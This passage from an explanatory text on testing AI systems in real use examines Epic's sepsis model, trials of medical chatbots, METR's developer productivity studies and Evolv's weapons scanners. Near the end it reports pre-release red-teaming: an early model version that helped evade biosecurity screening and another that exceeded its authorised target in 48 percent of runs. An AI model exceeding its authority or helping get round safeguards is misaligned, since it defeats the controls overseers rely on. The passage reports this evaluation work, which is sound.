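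Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes and set the start of sepsis as the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, objected in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that this had trained the model to predict the sepsis cases clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised them. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and counted only the model's scores from before sepsis began.

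Singh did not think Epic had made a mistake in its analysis. The two sides had measured different things. Dutta and colleagues mention another outside study that identified sepsis from diagnosis codes and found an AUROC of 0.83, at the top of Epic's range. That suggests the definition of sepsis explains much of the gap.

The model's inputs made the problem worse because they included antibiotic orders. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so the order helps the model predict sepsis but gives the doctor no new information. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this mattered by scoring the model three times on 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, using fewer of its predictions each time.

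| Predictions included | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79 percent | 16 percent |
| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38 percent | 8 percent |
| Only those before that point and before staff ordered tests or treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20 percent | 5 percent |

In 85 percent of the sepsis cases, staff had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the definition. The last row therefore covers the period when a warning would have been most useful, and the model did no better than guessing in that period.

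Copying doctors' suspicions explains at most part of the drop from 0.62 to 0.47. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no doctors' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. Prediction is harder for any model early in a patient's stay, because the hospital knows less about the patient then. But the AUROC of Epic's model fell further, as one would expect if the model relied partly on doctors' orders.

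Kamran and colleagues call this label leakage. It differs from most of the leakage described earlier because the model would have the antibiotic order in everyday use, so a silent trial would not remove it. The tester has to compare the time of each prediction with when staff first acted.

*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 visits in Houston. Among patients who had both an alert and sepsis, half of the alerts came after sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

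### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the 2021 study. According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said the researchers had used a hypothetical configuration and skipped the tuning that a hospital should do first. They had chosen a low threshold, which would suit a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients. Epic said a higher threshold would suit ward doctors and nurses because it would produce fewer false alarms.

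The threshold affects sensitivity and PPV. Michigan was using a threshold score of 6, within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms only by missing more cases, and the system already missed two-thirds of them. Changing the threshold could not have changed the AUROC, which covers all thresholds. Tuning version 1 seems to have meant mainly choosing when it sent alerts and who received them, since Dutta and colleagues describe its formula as fixed.

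Epic's better argument was that the model should be judged by the patients whom staff would otherwise miss. It pointed out that the model had flagged 183 sepsis patients at Michigan who did not get antibiotics in time. The researchers had cited the same patients, only 7 percent of the sepsis cases, as evidence of failure. The model flagged about 7,000 patients in total, so staff would have had to check about 38 to find each of the 183. That might be worthwhile if a check took a nurse one minute, but probably not if it meant blood tests and a doctor's visit.

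After the 2024 study, Epic cited results for patients instead. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* quotes a spokesperson as saying that published studies had linked the model to 44 percent lower odds of dying from sepsis and to antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner. Dutta and colleagues are cautious about the mortality figure. The study behind it used billing codes to identify patients and compared those treated before and after the hospital introduced the alerts. Staff who were paying more attention to sepsis may have recorded more mild cases, which would lower the death rate even if care did not improve.

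### Version 2 and its false alarms

Epic released a new version in 2022 that used a more flexible kind of model and switched to Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis. According to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review, the company said Sepsis-3 had not existed when it developed the original version. Hospitals could also retrain the new version on their own patients' data.

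In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the updated model on 227,091 visits to four US health systems: the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU), Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and MetroHealth in Cleveland. Wong and a co-author, Singh, had both worked on the critical 2021 study. The team set a separate threshold for each health system so that the model would catch 60 percent of sepsis cases.

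| | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1 percent | 6.4 percent | 3.5 percent | 1.8 percent |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60 percent sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| PPV | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86, and this time the claim held up. Only Michigan fell below that range, by 0.01. The new version also outperformed version 1 at every site. On the same patients, version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its PPV from 0.07 to 0.14.

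Most of the new model's alerts were still false because few visits involve sepsis. In the Michigan data, 41 of every 1,000 visits did.

- True alerts: 0.60 × 41 = 24.6
- False alarms: (1 − 0.83) × 959 = 163
- PPV: 24.6 / (24.6 + 163) = 13 percent

About seven of every eight flagged patients did not develop sepsis, although Epic's AUROC claim was sound. Michigan would need a specificity of 97.4 percent to raise the PPV to 50 percent at the same sensitivity. Dutta and colleagues report that Epic's own validation gave a PPV of 14 to 20 percent at 60 percent sensitivity. Epic had not hidden this, so a customer who read past the AUROC could have expected mostly false alarms.

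The four systems also rank differently by PPV than by AUROC. MetroHealth had the best AUROC, but OHSU had the best PPV, because sepsis was more than three times as common there. If sepsis were as rare at Michigan as at MetroHealth, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, Michigan's PPV would drop to about 6 percent.

A hospital can't safely copy another's threshold either. Epic suggested starting with a threshold of 25. At Michigan, that would have caught fewer than 60 percent of the cases, while at Emory it would have caught more, with more false alarms. The results probably varied partly because each health system had retrained the model, so a score of 25 did not mean the same thing everywhere. A hospital could choose its threshold in the first half of a silent trial and measure the results in the second half.

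The 60 percent sensitivity does not cover all sepsis patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour of a visit if no blood count was available, because the model was unreliable without one. They therefore had to exclude patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count, who made up 10 percent of sepsis cases at Emory and 30 percent at Michigan. Including them, the model gave a usable warning in only about 42 percent of Michigan's cases. Faster blood tests might help more patients there than a better model would.

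The mix of patients may explain some of the variation in AUROC. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model does better with sepsis that begins outside the hospital and worse at specialist centres with complex patients. People who are plainly well are also easier for a model to classify. At Mass General Brigham, 68 percent of visits were to emergency departments and ended with the patient going home. The AUROC was 0.89 for all visits but only 0.75 for patients admitted from the emergency department. The AUROCs at Emory and MetroHealth, where half of all visits lasted about five hours or less, may have been higher for the same reason.

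Version 2 seems to depend less on doctors' suspicions than version 1 did. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before staff first ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test (a blood test often used when doctors suspect sepsis), the AUROC fell by just 0.01 to 0.03. The evidence from Mass General Brigham is more mixed. Leaving out scores from after the antibiotic or culture orders did not change the AUROC under the Sepsis-3 definition, but leaving out those from after the first lactate order reduced it from 0.89 to 0.75.

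In the four-system study, staff could see the new model's alerts, which may have prompted some of the orders that Sepsis-3 counts as signs of infection. The effect was probably small, because Wong and colleagues found no change in sepsis rates after the switch and staff had already been getting alerts from version 1. The AUROC was also similar in the silent trial at Mass General Brigham, so the alerts are unlikely to explain the good result.

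### Scoring patients or predictions

The AUROCs in the table use one result per visit, but the model makes a new prediction every 15 minutes, and half of Michigan's patients received at least 93 predictions. A patient's score might cross the threshold on Monday, fall, and cross it again on Thursday, four hours before sepsis begins. Scoring by patient would count this case as caught, but scoring each prediction on whether sepsis begins within 12 hours would count Monday's alert as a false alarm.

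Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, scored version 2 of the sepsis model per patient and per prediction on the same 31,951 hospital visits. The data came from Tufts Medicine, a group of three hospitals in the Boston area, where the model was running silently and without local training. Scoring per prediction instead of per patient lowered the AUROC from 0.86 to 0.62 and the PPV from 14.5 to 4 percent.

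Their per-patient method favoured the model in two ways. For patients who developed sepsis, it used the highest score from the eight hours beforehand and ignored earlier false alarms. For everyone else, it used the highest score of the whole visit, but half of those visits lasted less than five hours, which left little time for a false alarm. The per-prediction method compared patients at the same hour after arrival, so the model got no credit for distinguishing people who would soon go home from those ill enough to stay for days.

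The gap was smaller in the four-system study, where the AUROC per prediction was 0.75 to 0.85 with a 12-hour window. Local training and the way Tuttle and colleagues averaged their results over time may each account for some of the difference.

The results also depend on the length of the window. At Michigan, staff would have to deal with 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis that began within 12 hours, but eight to find one that began at any time during the stay. In the Houston study of version 1, the PPV was 7.6 percent for sepsis within six hours and 31.4 percent for the whole stay.

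The right way to score depends on what an alert is for. If it puts a patient on a watch list for the rest of the stay, scoring per patient makes sense. If each alert sends a nurse to the bedside, the hospital needs the result per prediction, with a time window short enough for the visit to be useful. The hospital should also test any rule for muting repeated alerts. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated silencing the model for eight hours after each alert, the AUROC per prediction fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms blocked later, correct alerts.

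### Training the model on local patients

If hospitals differ this much, adapting the model to each one seems sensible. Patel and colleagues recommend this, and Epic advises using at least 35,000 visits. Local training lets the model learn from a hospital's own patients and recording habits. At Mass General Brigham, the locally trained model did slightly better than Epic had reported, whereas models usually do worse outside the hospitals where they were developed.

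The evidence that local training caused the improvement is still weak. Version 2 beat version 1 on the same patients, but it also had a different design and a different definition of sepsis. All four health systems had trained version 2 locally, so Wong and colleagues could not say how it would have performed without local training. The model without local training had an AUROC of 0.86 per patient at Tufts, which is within the range of the locally trained ones. A hospital could settle the question by silently running the model with and without local training on the same patients.

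Local training also makes testing more important, because each hospital ends up with a model that nobody has tested. Epic's published results describe related models. The hospital has to keep its training patients out of the test, as Mass General Brigham did by using visits from different years. A hospital with 10,000 visits a year would need three and a half years of records for training alone, and its practices may have changed since the earliest records.

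### The cost of testing at every hospital

According to Wong and colleagues, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 in August 2025. Validating this one product at every hospital would take about 180 years of work, assuming each hospital needed three months of an analyst's time. Many hospitals have no one who could do the work. An editorial published with the 2021 study, as summarised by Fierce Healthcare, argued that health systems should employ data scientists to do this validation. It also warned that hospitals might be unable to validate more complex models, in which case developers would have to publish more or provide their code and data.

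Small hospitals see too few cases to measure a model's sensitivity precisely in a short time, and money can't easily solve that. The Mass General Brigham trial included two small rural hospitals, which together saw 102 cases of sepsis in five and a half months. One hospital of that size would need almost a year to see 100 cases. If the model caught 60 of them, the confidence interval for its sensitivity would still run from 50 to 69 percent.

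A long validation would also leave organisations with version 1, the worse model, for longer. More than 100 were still using it in August 2025. They could run version 2 silently while keeping version 1's alerts on, but those alerts would be somewhat less accurate than version 2's.

These are good reasons to share the work, but they don't justify skipping it. Organisations can test on behalf of all their hospitals, which would reduce the 180 years to about 24. They can also share methods without sharing patients' data. In the four-system study, each system ran the same analysis on its own records, and the researchers combined only the results. Epic, which makes the software the hospitals use, could supply the analysis ready-made, though outsiders should check its definition of sepsis.

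Patel and colleagues recommend that every organisation at least run a model silently before using it. Even a few weeks would let a small hospital check that the inputs arrive correctly and count the alerts. At 60 percent sensitivity, the model flagged about 19 percent of visits at Michigan and 5 percent at MetroHealth. A small hospital that expected a rate near 5 percent and got one near 19 percent would know something was wrong long before it had seen 100 cases of sepsis.

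## Trials with the people who will use the system

That small hospital can use a silent trial to estimate how many alerts its nurses would get, but not to learn how they would respond. They might check every flagged patient, or they might start dismissing the alerts after a week of false alarms. To find out, the hospital has to let the nurses see the alerts and act on them.

### Why good outputs can lead to bad decisions

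A person using a system can do much worse than the system does alone. Suppose a medical chatbot gives the right advice 95 percent of the time when it has all the relevant details. If users supply those details 60 percent of the time and follow right advice 80 percent of the time, the chatbot leads to the right decision in about 46 percent of cases (0.95 × 0.60 × 0.80).

Staff also learn to ignore alerts. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a paper on chatbots that advise patients, notes that studies of medication warnings report high override rates and inappropriate alerts. It is reasonable to ignore a system that is usually wrong, but staff who do so will also miss its correct alerts.

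Other users trust a system too much. In the earlier example, the marketing agency's editors caught 40 of every 100 AI-written articles and the detector caught 53. If their mistakes were unrelated and the agency followed up every article that either the editors or the detector flagged, together they would catch about 72. If the editors stopped checking articles that the detector had not flagged, the agency would catch at most 53.

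### Pilots, before-and-after comparisons and randomised trials

In an observed pilot, a small group of volunteers uses the system for real work while testers watch and keep records. Pilots are good at exposing practical problems, such as a confusing screen or an alert that arrives during a shift change. They can't show whether the work would have gone just as well without the system. The volunteers may also be more enthusiastic than later users.

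A before-and-after comparison needs only records that the organisation may already keep, but the system is rarely the only thing that changed. Timing alone can make a system look effective. Suppose a school averages 12 weapons incidents a year and buys a scanner after an unusually bad year with 20. Incidents will probably fall by about 40 percent the next year even if the scanner does nothing. Comparing the school with similar schools that bought no scanner would help reveal this.

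In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the system, so the groups differ only by luck and by the system itself. This gives the best evidence that a system causes an improvement, though the result applies to the version, users and place in the trial. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which the chatbot was frozen before any patients enrolled, so that the results would describe a single version. The trial also included a group of patients who used the chatbot with help from staff, which can show whether patients manage well enough alone.

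The tester also has to decide what to randomise. If the same doctor sees some patients with an AI tool and others without it, the doctor may learn from the tool and treat both groups differently. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) dealt with this by randomising twice. It randomly assigned 117 of 179 physicians to use a chatbot in some visits, then randomly chose which of their patients would get it. Comparing their patients who did not get the chatbot with the patients of the other 62 physicians shows whether its influence spread to visits without it.

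### Members of the public using medical chatbots

*New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial at the University of Oxford with 1,298 online participants, selected to represent UK adults. Doctors wrote medical scenarios, such as a young man who gets a severe headache after a night out with friends. Participants had to say what the problem might be and what to do next, such as seeing a GP or going to A&E.

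Three groups each used a different language model: GPT-4o, Command R+ or Llama 3. People in a fourth group used any method they liked, and most chose a search engine. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) reports that the models alone identified the condition in 94.9 percent of scenarios, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5 percent. According to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, the models alone chose the right next step just over 56 percent of the time, compared with about 44 percent for people using them. People without a chatbot identified the condition more than 40 percent of the time, significantly more often than people with one, but the two groups did about equally well at choosing the next step.

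Communication failed in both directions. Participants often didn't know which details mattered. One mentioned severe stomach pains but left out details of their severity, location and frequency that would have pointed to gallstones, and the model suggested indigestion. About half of the mistakes seemed to come from such missing information, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026).

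The models gave both good and bad suggestions, and users struggled to tell them apart. Some users ignored a correct diagnosis. Small differences in wording also affected the advice users received. Two participants described symptoms of the same condition, bleeding around the brain, to GPT-4o. The one who had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever" got correct advice to seek help immediately. The one with a "terrible headache" read that it might be a migraine and that resting in a dark room would help, advice that could have been fatal.

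A doctor would have asked for the details that users left out, so it would be unfair to blame the omissions entirely on users. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking a history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. Testing a chatbot on a complete written case skips history-taking, where doctors do much of their diagnostic work.

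The participants were acting out scenarios, and people who are actually ill may describe their symptoms better or worse. The models were among the best available in late 2024 but are now well out of date. Still, more medical knowledge could have done little to improve a score of 94.9 percent, so a newer model would help these users mainly by asking better questions and giving clearer answers.

Some newer trials suggest that the design of the conversation matters. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a trial offered to 5,960 US adults through the Google Health App. It compared an ordinary chatbot with two versions of an agent that led people step by step through preparing for a doctor's visit. Clinicians rated the agents' conversations as more comprehensive and better suited to each patient, and more of the agents' users said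 they felt prepared. But the trial had no group without AI, and people who feel prepared don't necessarily make better decisions.

Users' own knowledge probably matters too. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial with 68 medical students. Those who could use a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5 percent of the time, compared with 32.4 percent for those who could not. The cases were again written, so the trial doesn't show what the students would do with patients.

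Tests without users can't settle these questions. *CARE-Bench* reports that one study gave written cases to ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, and found that it recommended too little urgency in 51.6 percent of clear emergencies. A reply, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), argues that the test's rigid format changed the model's behaviour. It also points out that the case writers had already sorted out the symptoms. The reply concludes that testers should measure how much the format affects the score, but it does not conclude that natural conversation fixes the problem.

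### An AI tool that improved clinicians' decisions in Kenya

A tool can avoid some of these problems by checking work that people already do. At Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, AI Consult reads the notes clinicians type during a visit and warns them of possible mistakes. The clinicians don't have to know what to ask it. A 2025 study by OpenAI and Penda Health covered nearly 40,000 visits and found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors with the tool, as Devex reports.

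A randomised trial followed, with more than 9,600 patients at 16 clinics. According to ReachMD, the researchers randomised 103 clinical officers, who see patients on their own much as nurse practitioners do. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that the tool was safe and improved clinical decisions. But the rate of treatment failure did not differ significantly, at 2.2 percent of visits with the tool and 2.0 percent without it.

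The trial therefore showed better decisions but not better health, and it was too small to rule out a useful effect on health. With about 4,800 patients in each group, a simple calculation gives a range for the tool's effect from 0.4 percentage points fewer treatment failures to 0.8 points more. The proper range is wider because patients of the same clinician are not independent cases. The tool could have prevented a fifth of treatment failures, or caused some, without the trial detecting it.

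One clinical officer told NPR, in a story carried by Michigan Public (2026), that the tool had helped her catch an infant's heart defect she would otherwise have missed. Her account shows how the tool can help, but users are less likely to notice when a tool has led them to make a mistake.

### Software developers' impressions of their own speed

Even experts can misjudge whether a tool is helping them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks, which took two hours on average, on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years.

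For each task, the developers predicted how long it would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Listing the tasks beforehand mattered because a developer with an AI tool might write longer code or split a job into smaller pieces, which would look like higher output even if no more work got done.

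The table shows the results for a task that would take 100 minutes without AI.

| | Time with AI |
|---|---|
| Developers' prediction | 76 minutes |
| Economists' prediction | 61 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' prediction | 62 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 80 minutes |
| Measured | 119 minutes |

The confidence interval for the measured slowdown ran from 2 to 39 percent, so its size was uncertain. But the developers were wrong even about the direction of the effect, and still believed after the trial that AI had saved them a fifth of their time. A developer does each task only once, with or without AI, and never sees how long it would have taken the other way.

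The slowdown was measured with tools from early 2025 and doesn't show how current ones perform. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). Ten developers from the first trial took 18 percent less time with AI (confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more). The 47 new recruits took 4 percent less (from 15 percent less to 9 percent more).

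METR thinks the real gains were probably larger than measured, because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 percent said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. Suppose all tasks take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time for a third of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI then saves 17 percent overall, but if developers withhold the tasks that it speeds up, the trial will find no saving.

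Cutting the pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made recruitment harder too. Some developers also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. METR concluded that recent models speed developers up, but that this design could no longer measure by how much. Its options include shorter, better-paid trials and giving everyone a fixed set of tasks. An organisation that wants a randomised trial should probably run it before its staff come to depend on the tool.

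A trial that measures only how quickly each person finishes a task can also miss extra review work and errors. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites records from 22,000 developers. By May 2026, individual gains had persisted, but time spent reviewing code, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster. These records don't come from a randomised trial, so AI may not have caused all of the growth.

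### Evolv's promises to schools

Evolv Technology markets its walk-through scanners as an AI-powered alternative to metal detectors. By late 2024, more than 800 US schools had them. According to the FTC, Evolv claimed the scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless items without anyone having to empty their pockets. It also claimed they would cut labour costs by 70 percent compared with metal detectors.

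The school district in Utica, New York, bought Evolv's AI scanner for 13 schools in March 2022 for $3.7 million, according to the BBC's *AI scanner used in hundreds of US schools misses knives*. At a parents' night that October, a law enforcement officer carrying a service revolver walked through it twice without setting off an alarm. The Intercept's *AI Tries (and Fails) to Detect Weapons in Schools* (2023) reports that the district then contacted Evolv, which told it to raise the sensitivity to the highest level. The scanner later identified a seven-year-old's lunch box as a bomb.

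On October 31, a student carried a knife through the scanner at Proctor High School and stabbed another student repeatedly. The FTC says the knife was seven inches long, while the BBC says it was more than nine. The FTC also says that the settings were changed after the stabbing and that the change produced a false-alarm rate of 50 percent. The district replaced the high school's scanners with ten metal detectors. Staff at its other schools later found three more knives, none with the scanners.

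The district could have exposed the problem before the purchase by asking a police officer to spend a morning walking through the scanner with guns and knives. A single miss would have disproved the claim that it detects all weapons. In an earlier private test, the scanner had missed large knives in 10 of 24 walk-throughs (42 percent, with a confidence interval of 24 to 61 percent). Those misses refuted the claim, even though the test was too small to measure the miss rate precisely.

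Evolv published that test report without the failures and said it had removed information for security reasons. The FTC's complaint, as summarised in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), alleges that Evolv helped design the test and remove negative findings while advertising the tester as "fully independent".

### One setting, two kinds of cost

A more sensitive setting catches more weapons, but it also flags more laptops and water bottles, and someone has to check each one. Suppose 1,000 students enter a school within 30 minutes each morning, students try to bring in 10 knives a year, and a staff member takes 30 seconds to clear each false alarm. The numbers of missed knives are invented. The highest false-alarm rate is the one the FTC gives for Utica, the middle one is half that, and the lowest is close to what New York police later reported.

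| False-alarm rate | Knives missed per year | False alarms each morning | Time to clear them | Staff needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 percent | 6 | 40 | 20 minutes | 1 |
| 25 percent | 4 | 250 | 2 hours 5 minutes | 5 |
| 50 percent | 2 | 500 | 4 hours 10 minutes | 9 |

Moving from the middle setting to the highest would catch two more knives a year and take 375 more hours of staff time over 180 school days. A school might reasonably accept the extra hours, but it could not also expect to save 70 percent on labour. Evolv introduced a more sensitive setting in 2023 but warned that it would still miss some knives, would cause more false alarms and might require more staff. It also advised schools to add conveyor belts so that staff could divert harmless items by hand, which made the process more like using a metal detector.

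Real schools have faced a similar burden. In Dorchester County, Maryland, scanners raised 33,515 alerts in 145,460 scans over seven months, and staff confirmed 123 weapons, or one for every 272 alerts. In Hemet, California, where students were going back through the scanners two or three times, an Evolv manager advised staff to clear the threat without finding out what had set off the alarm. After waving through hundreds of laptops, staff may not check the next bag carefully. In Pittsburgh, a scanner flagged a gun, but the school failed to confiscate it.

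Students may also trust the scanners more than they should. In a video made by the Charlotte-Mecklenburg school district in North Carolina, one student said, "I know that I'm not going to be threatened with any firearms".

### The New York subway pilot

In the summer of 2024, New York police tried Evolv's scanners at 20 subway stations for 30 days. ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns* reports that 2,749 scans produced 118 false alarms and found 12 knives and no guns. The false-alarm rate was 4.3 percent. If all 12 knives count as correct alerts, the PPV (the share of alerts that were correct) was about 9 percent, but the police would not say whether any of the knives were illegal.

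The pilot's results don't quite support the Legal Aid Society's description of it as "objectively a failure". The scanners may have found no guns because nobody carried one through, because people with guns avoided those entrances, or because the scanners missed them. By the rule of three, the rate at which the scanners would find guns could still be as high as one in about 900 passengers, in a system with millions of passengers.

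The pilot's main weakness was that it could not measure sensitivity, because the police did not know how many weapons had passed through. To test the scanner and its operators together, they could have sent plain-clothes officers through with unloaded guns at random times, without warning the staff. The police also did not disclose how long each screening took, how many officers it needed or how many riders refused, which are the things a pilot can measure best.

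### The settlement and the satisfied customers

In November 2024, Evolv agreed to settle the FTC's case without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) bars the company from making claims about detection, false alarms, speed or labour costs that it can't support with evidence. Evolv also had to let certain schools that signed contracts between April 2022 and June 2023 cancel them within 60 days of a notice.

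The right to cancel does not cover schools that ran a pilot of at least 30 days before buying, bought 15 or more scanners, or added more scanners more than 45 days after first using one. These exclusions seem to be based on the assumption that such schools had a fair chance to discover the scanners' limits. That is reasonable for false alarms, which staff notice on the first day, but a school would learn little about missed weapons from a 30-day pilot without planted weapons.

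Many customers wanted to keep Evolv's scanners. In *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action*, Cera and Koppelman interviewed school safety directors who praised the scanners, though an investment fund affiliated with the article's publisher held Evolv shares. The director in Niagara Falls liked being able to see where on the body a suspected weapon was. The director in Madera, California, ran his own test by having law enforcement officers walk through with "every weapon imaginable". He was satisfied with the results, though he said small knives could get through on lighter settings.

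Schools have also caught guns with the scanners, including one at a high school in Champaign, Illinois. In Alexandria, Virginia, weapons-related incidents at secondary schools fell by 71 percent during a pilot. Half of the nearly 1,900 people who answered a survey there agreed that the schools had become safer, while 27 percent disagreed. The Granite School District in Utah called its scanners an "effective deterrent". KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools* reports costs of $280,000 for a four-year lease and $250,000 a year for staff, so staff account for almost 80 percent of the four-year total.

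These opinions deserve some weight because the directors use the scanners every day and can judge queues and false alarms for themselves. They are much less able to judge misses because, like METR's developers, they see only what happened with the tool. If a student brings in a knife undetected and takes it home again, the incident is never recorded.

The fall in incidents is also hard to interpret. The scanners may have deterred students from bringing weapons, which would be a success even if they often missed the weapons that students did bring. But Alexandria's figure is a before-and-after comparison, so it can't rule out that incidents would have fallen without the scanners.

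A district that can't install scanners everywhere at once could learn more by randomly choosing which schools get them first. It could compare weapons incidents, queues and staff hours at schools with and without scanners for a year. Stabbings and shootings are too rare for such a trial to show an effect on them, so the district would still need to send testers through the scanners with weapons.

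## Testing general-purpose models and agents before release

A weapons scanner only has to detect weapons, so a school district can test it by sending officers through with knives. A general-purpose AI model may be used to write software and to answer questions about a rash. Its developer can't list everything customers will ask of it, let alone draw a random sample of those requests. Developers therefore test many abilities separately, and each customer has to work out which results are relevant to its own use.

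### What developers test

Most developers start with dozens of benchmarks, which are quick to run and produce scores they can compare with the previous model's. They also ask experts to probe for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, which is called red-teaming.

Testing a model before release can get faults fixed before anyone relies on it. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how the biosecurity organisation got access to OpenAI's model on October 26, three weeks before its release. An early version without the separate filters that screen conversations about biology rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request in the test. Versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the fault was in one layer of protection. The repeat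 test is good evidence that OpenAI fixed the fault, but a test using requests OpenAI had never seen would be better evidence.

Agents, which are systems that take actions such as running programs or filling in forms over many steps, need longer tests. An agent that gets each step right 98 percent of the time and can't correct mistakes will finish a 20-step task 67 percent of the time and a 100-step task only 13 percent. Real agents often notice and fix their mistakes, so testers have to run whole tasks rather than rely on this calculation.

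Developers also test what a model does when it has a chance to misbehave. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test of whether a model will exceed its authority to complete a difficult or impossible task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond the authorised target 48 percent of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 percent after 100 runs without a violation, or 0.3 percent after 1,000.

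The developer publishes the results in a system card, a document released with the model that describes the tests, safeguards and known problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on health advice, made-up facts, deception and attempts to trick the model into breaking its rules. It also includes tests by outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). But the company selling the model writes the card and decides what goes into it.

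### The system card for Claude Fable 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026, with one system card for both. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are the same underlying model. Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos is for organisations Anthropic has approved. The table shows some of the scores and settings from Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, which refers readers to the system card for the methods.

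| What the developer claims | Test and score | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Writes software | FrontierCode 2.0, 49.1 percent | Fable at "Xhigh" effort, safeguards on |
| Answers expert questions in many subjects | Humanity's Last Exam, 74.2 percent | Fable with tools |
| Reads charts | Chartography, 73.4 percent | Fable without tools |
| Operates a computer | OSWorld 2.1, 89.3 percent | Fable on part of an offline set of tasks |
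| Finds known software flaws | CVE Rediscovery, 89.6 percent | Mythos, not Fable |
| Controls robots | RoboDojo Sim, 64.9 percent | Fable in simulation, run by Anthropic itself |
| Does freelance work | Remote Labor Index, 41.3 percent | Fable at high effort |

The settings matter most in the cybersecurity row. Fable routes many security questions to weaker models, so a company that bought it for security work could not expect a score of 89.6 percent. On another security test, CyScenarioBench, Mythos scored 76.3 percent and OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber scored 61 percent. According to a footnote, the developers used different tasks, so the scores don't show which model is better.

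Which model ranks higher can also depend on the scoring method. On AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, Fable beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 by 66.1 to 61.2 percent when graders used a checklist. Opus led by 1,800 points to 1,785 on the same test's Elo rating, which is based on head-to-head comparisons. That lead is small, since it means judges should prefer Opus's work about 52 percent of the time.

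The card also covers danger. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the card's results from trials in which teams had 16 hours to work on difficult scientific scenarios with Mythos. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in that time without the model, and in the other, 14 of 16 said the same. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without Mythos would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no report had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overestimating how new an idea was.

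Like the software developers in METR's trial, these participants were guessing what they would have done without AI. Giving the same scenarios to teams without the model would test their guess.

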